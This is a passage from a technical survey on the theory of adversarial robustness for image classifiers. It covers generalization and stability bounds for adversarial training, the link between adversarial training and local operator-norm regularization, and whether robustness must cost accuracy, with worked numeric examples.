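Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) combined adversarial training with limits on the layers' spectral norms in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that Farnia et al.'s bound assumes the learner knows the attack in advance. This is a strong assumption because real attackers can choose any attack.

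*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) extends the spectral section's noisy-weights argument to robust risk. An example's worst-case margin is its smallest margin over a ball around the input. If noise in the weights changes the margin by at most t at every point of the ball, it also changes the smallest margin by at most t. The earlier argument therefore still works for a Euclidean ball of radius r if B + r replaces B as the limit on input length.

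The resulting bounds exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, and the paper calls reducing them an open problem for both ordinary and robust risk. The bounds also explain little of the difference between the two gaps. If an image has length 28, an adversary who can change each value by 8/255 can move it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which raises the length limit by only 6%.

Mustafa and colleagues handle a wider range of attacks, including rotations. They replace each training example with a finite set of disturbed copies, chosen so that every permitted disturbance is close to one of them. The number of copies grows exponentially with the dimension of the disturbance, but only the square root of its logarithm enters the bound. The bound is still too large at image sizes. For a linear classifier trained on 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates each, a shift of 8/255 and all norms and thresholds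 set to 1, the main term is about 23, leaving out its unspecified constant.

### Kinks in the loss and the length of training

None of these bounds depends on how long training lasts, so they can't explain why robust error rises after the best checkpoint. Stability analyses of stochastic gradient descent do account for training length, but the standard analysis for convex losses assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes little when the weights change little. Adversarial loss can violate this assumption even when the ordinary loss is smooth.

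*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) traces the problem to weights at which the worst disturbance changes abruptly. With a single weight w, an adversary with radius r lowers the margin by r|w|. As w increases through zero, the best attack direction reverses and the slope of this term jumps from −r to r, so a larger radius makes the kink sharper.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) allows for such kinks by adding a constant η to the permitted change in slope. Here η = 2rL_z, where L_z limits how fast the slope with respect to the weights changes as the input moves. In the ordinary analysis, a step of size α on an example shared by the two training runs being compared never moves them apart. With kinks, it can add αη to the distance. If the loss has slope at most L, the bound on the expected gap after T steps becomes

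(2L²/n + Lη) × (α₁ + … + α_T).

For the run of ten passes in the Lasso section, the ordinary part is 0.2. With r = 8/255 and L_z = 1, the extra part is about 63. The extra part does not shrink as n grows, but the Rademacher bound shows that the robust gap of a linear classifier with bounded weights does shrink. For such classifiers, the extra part must therefore be due to a weakness in the analysis.

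The formula is consistent with the benefit of stopping early, but not with when robust error rises. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 passes, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The second half of training therefore increased the sum of the steps, and with it the bound, by only 5.5%, but robust error rose by 8 points in that half. The convex formula does not strictly apply to networks, but the mismatch makes it doubtful that accumulated kinks are the main cause of robust overfitting.

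Later analyses relax some of the assumptions:

- *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) covers non-convex losses. Its bound rises with the radius, and is smaller when training starts from weights with low robust risk.
- *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) treats adversarial loss as weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough squared penalty makes it convex. This holds whenever the ordinary loss is smooth. TRADES has the same kinks as plain adversarial training.
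- Zhang and colleagues give a bound for PRBench's setting that grows in proportion to T. With their slope and smoothness constants set to 1 and a radius of 8/255, it exceeds 1 after a single step. Setting the radius to zero reduces it by only 6%, so it does not isolate the effect of the adversary.

### Adversarial training as a local norm penalty

For support vector machines, a worst-case disturbance of the training set is equivalent to a penalty on the weights. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a related result for ReLU networks. Near an input x, such a network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches between zero and positive output. Its scores then change by J(x)v when the input moves by v, where J(x) is the matrix of slopes at x. The largest possible change in the scores is

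max{‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖ : ‖v‖ ≤ r} = r‖J(x)‖.

Here ‖J(x)‖ is the operator norm, which extends the spectral norm to other ways of measuring distance. Adding the left-hand side to the training loss is therefore the same as penalising the slope matrix at each training input.

The two-layer network from the first section shows how this differs from penalising layer norms. The product of its layer norms is 9, but J(x) has norm 1.5 at a positive input. With r = 0.1, the attack adds 0.15 to the loss, while the product of the norms would give 0.9.

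The theorem holds only if the whole ball around the input lies in one linear region and the attack maximises the change in the scores, measured by one of three common norms, rather than the classification loss. The proof also relies on the attack's search procedure matching power iteration, the method for estimating spectral norms, which happens only as the attack's step size goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't cover training on the cross-entropy loss of attacked images, which is what Schmidt and colleagues did.

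The SVM result holds for a disturbance of any size and uses the hinge loss itself, but it assumes non-separable data and a single disturbance budget shared across all training inputs. Its penalty, c‖w‖, does not depend on where the training inputs are, so it also limits the slope of the score at new inputs. The penalty of Roth and colleagues controls the slope only around training inputs. A network can keep this penalty small and still be steep around new inputs, so the equivalence does not rule out robust overfitting.

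In experiments on CIFAR-10, the local penalty and adversarial training produced about equally robust networks when tuned to the same ordinary accuracy. Both also reduced the norm of the slope matrix at test inputs. Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty, which acts on each layer's weights, had almost no effect on the slopes or robustness. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the penalty acting mostly in parts of the input space that contain no data. But their networks also used batch normalisation, which can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights, so the comparison does not show that every global limit would fail.

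### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness and accuracy can conflict no matter how much data the learner has. They constructed distributions in which an adversary can reverse the features that make a classifier accurate.

Suppose one feature equals the label, 1 or −1, 90% of the time. Another 10,000 features each average 0.05 times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. The average of these weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. But an adversary who can shift every feature by 0.1 can make the weak features point as clearly to the wrong label. An input with label 1 and strong feature 1 then looks like an undisturbed input from the 10% with label −1 and a misleading strong feature, so no classifier can label both correctly. A classifier with a 1% error rate without an attack can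 therefore be right under attack at most 9% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without an attack.

By contrast, Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in standard data sets are more than twice the usual attack radius apart. A classifier that changes slowly between the classes could therefore be both accurate and robust, so they attributed the observed trade-off between the two to training methods and poor generalisation. This agrees with the previous section's argument that a Lipschitz limit does not rule out any decision boundary.

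However, distances within a finite data set cannot settle the question. In the example with weak features, two inputs with different labels almost always differ by several units in some feature, far more than twice the adversary's 0.1. Any data set of realistic size would therefore look well separated, yet no classifier has a robust risk below 10%. People usually recognise attacked images without difficulty, as Schmidt and colleagues and Yin and colleagues note. This is a better reason to side with Yang and colleagues, because it suggests that accurate and robust classification is possible at those radii.

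Later results also suggest that limited data cause part of the drop in ordinary accuracy. In PRBench's 2025 comparison, adversarial training still reduced ordinary accuracy. But in 2026, generated training images raised both the certified and the ordinary accuracy of Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. This does not show that enough data would eliminate the drop.

The answer may also depend on the radius. If the adversary in the example can shift each feature by only 0.02, the average of the weak features still points to the right label by three standard deviations, and a classifier that uses this average has a robust error of about 0.1%.
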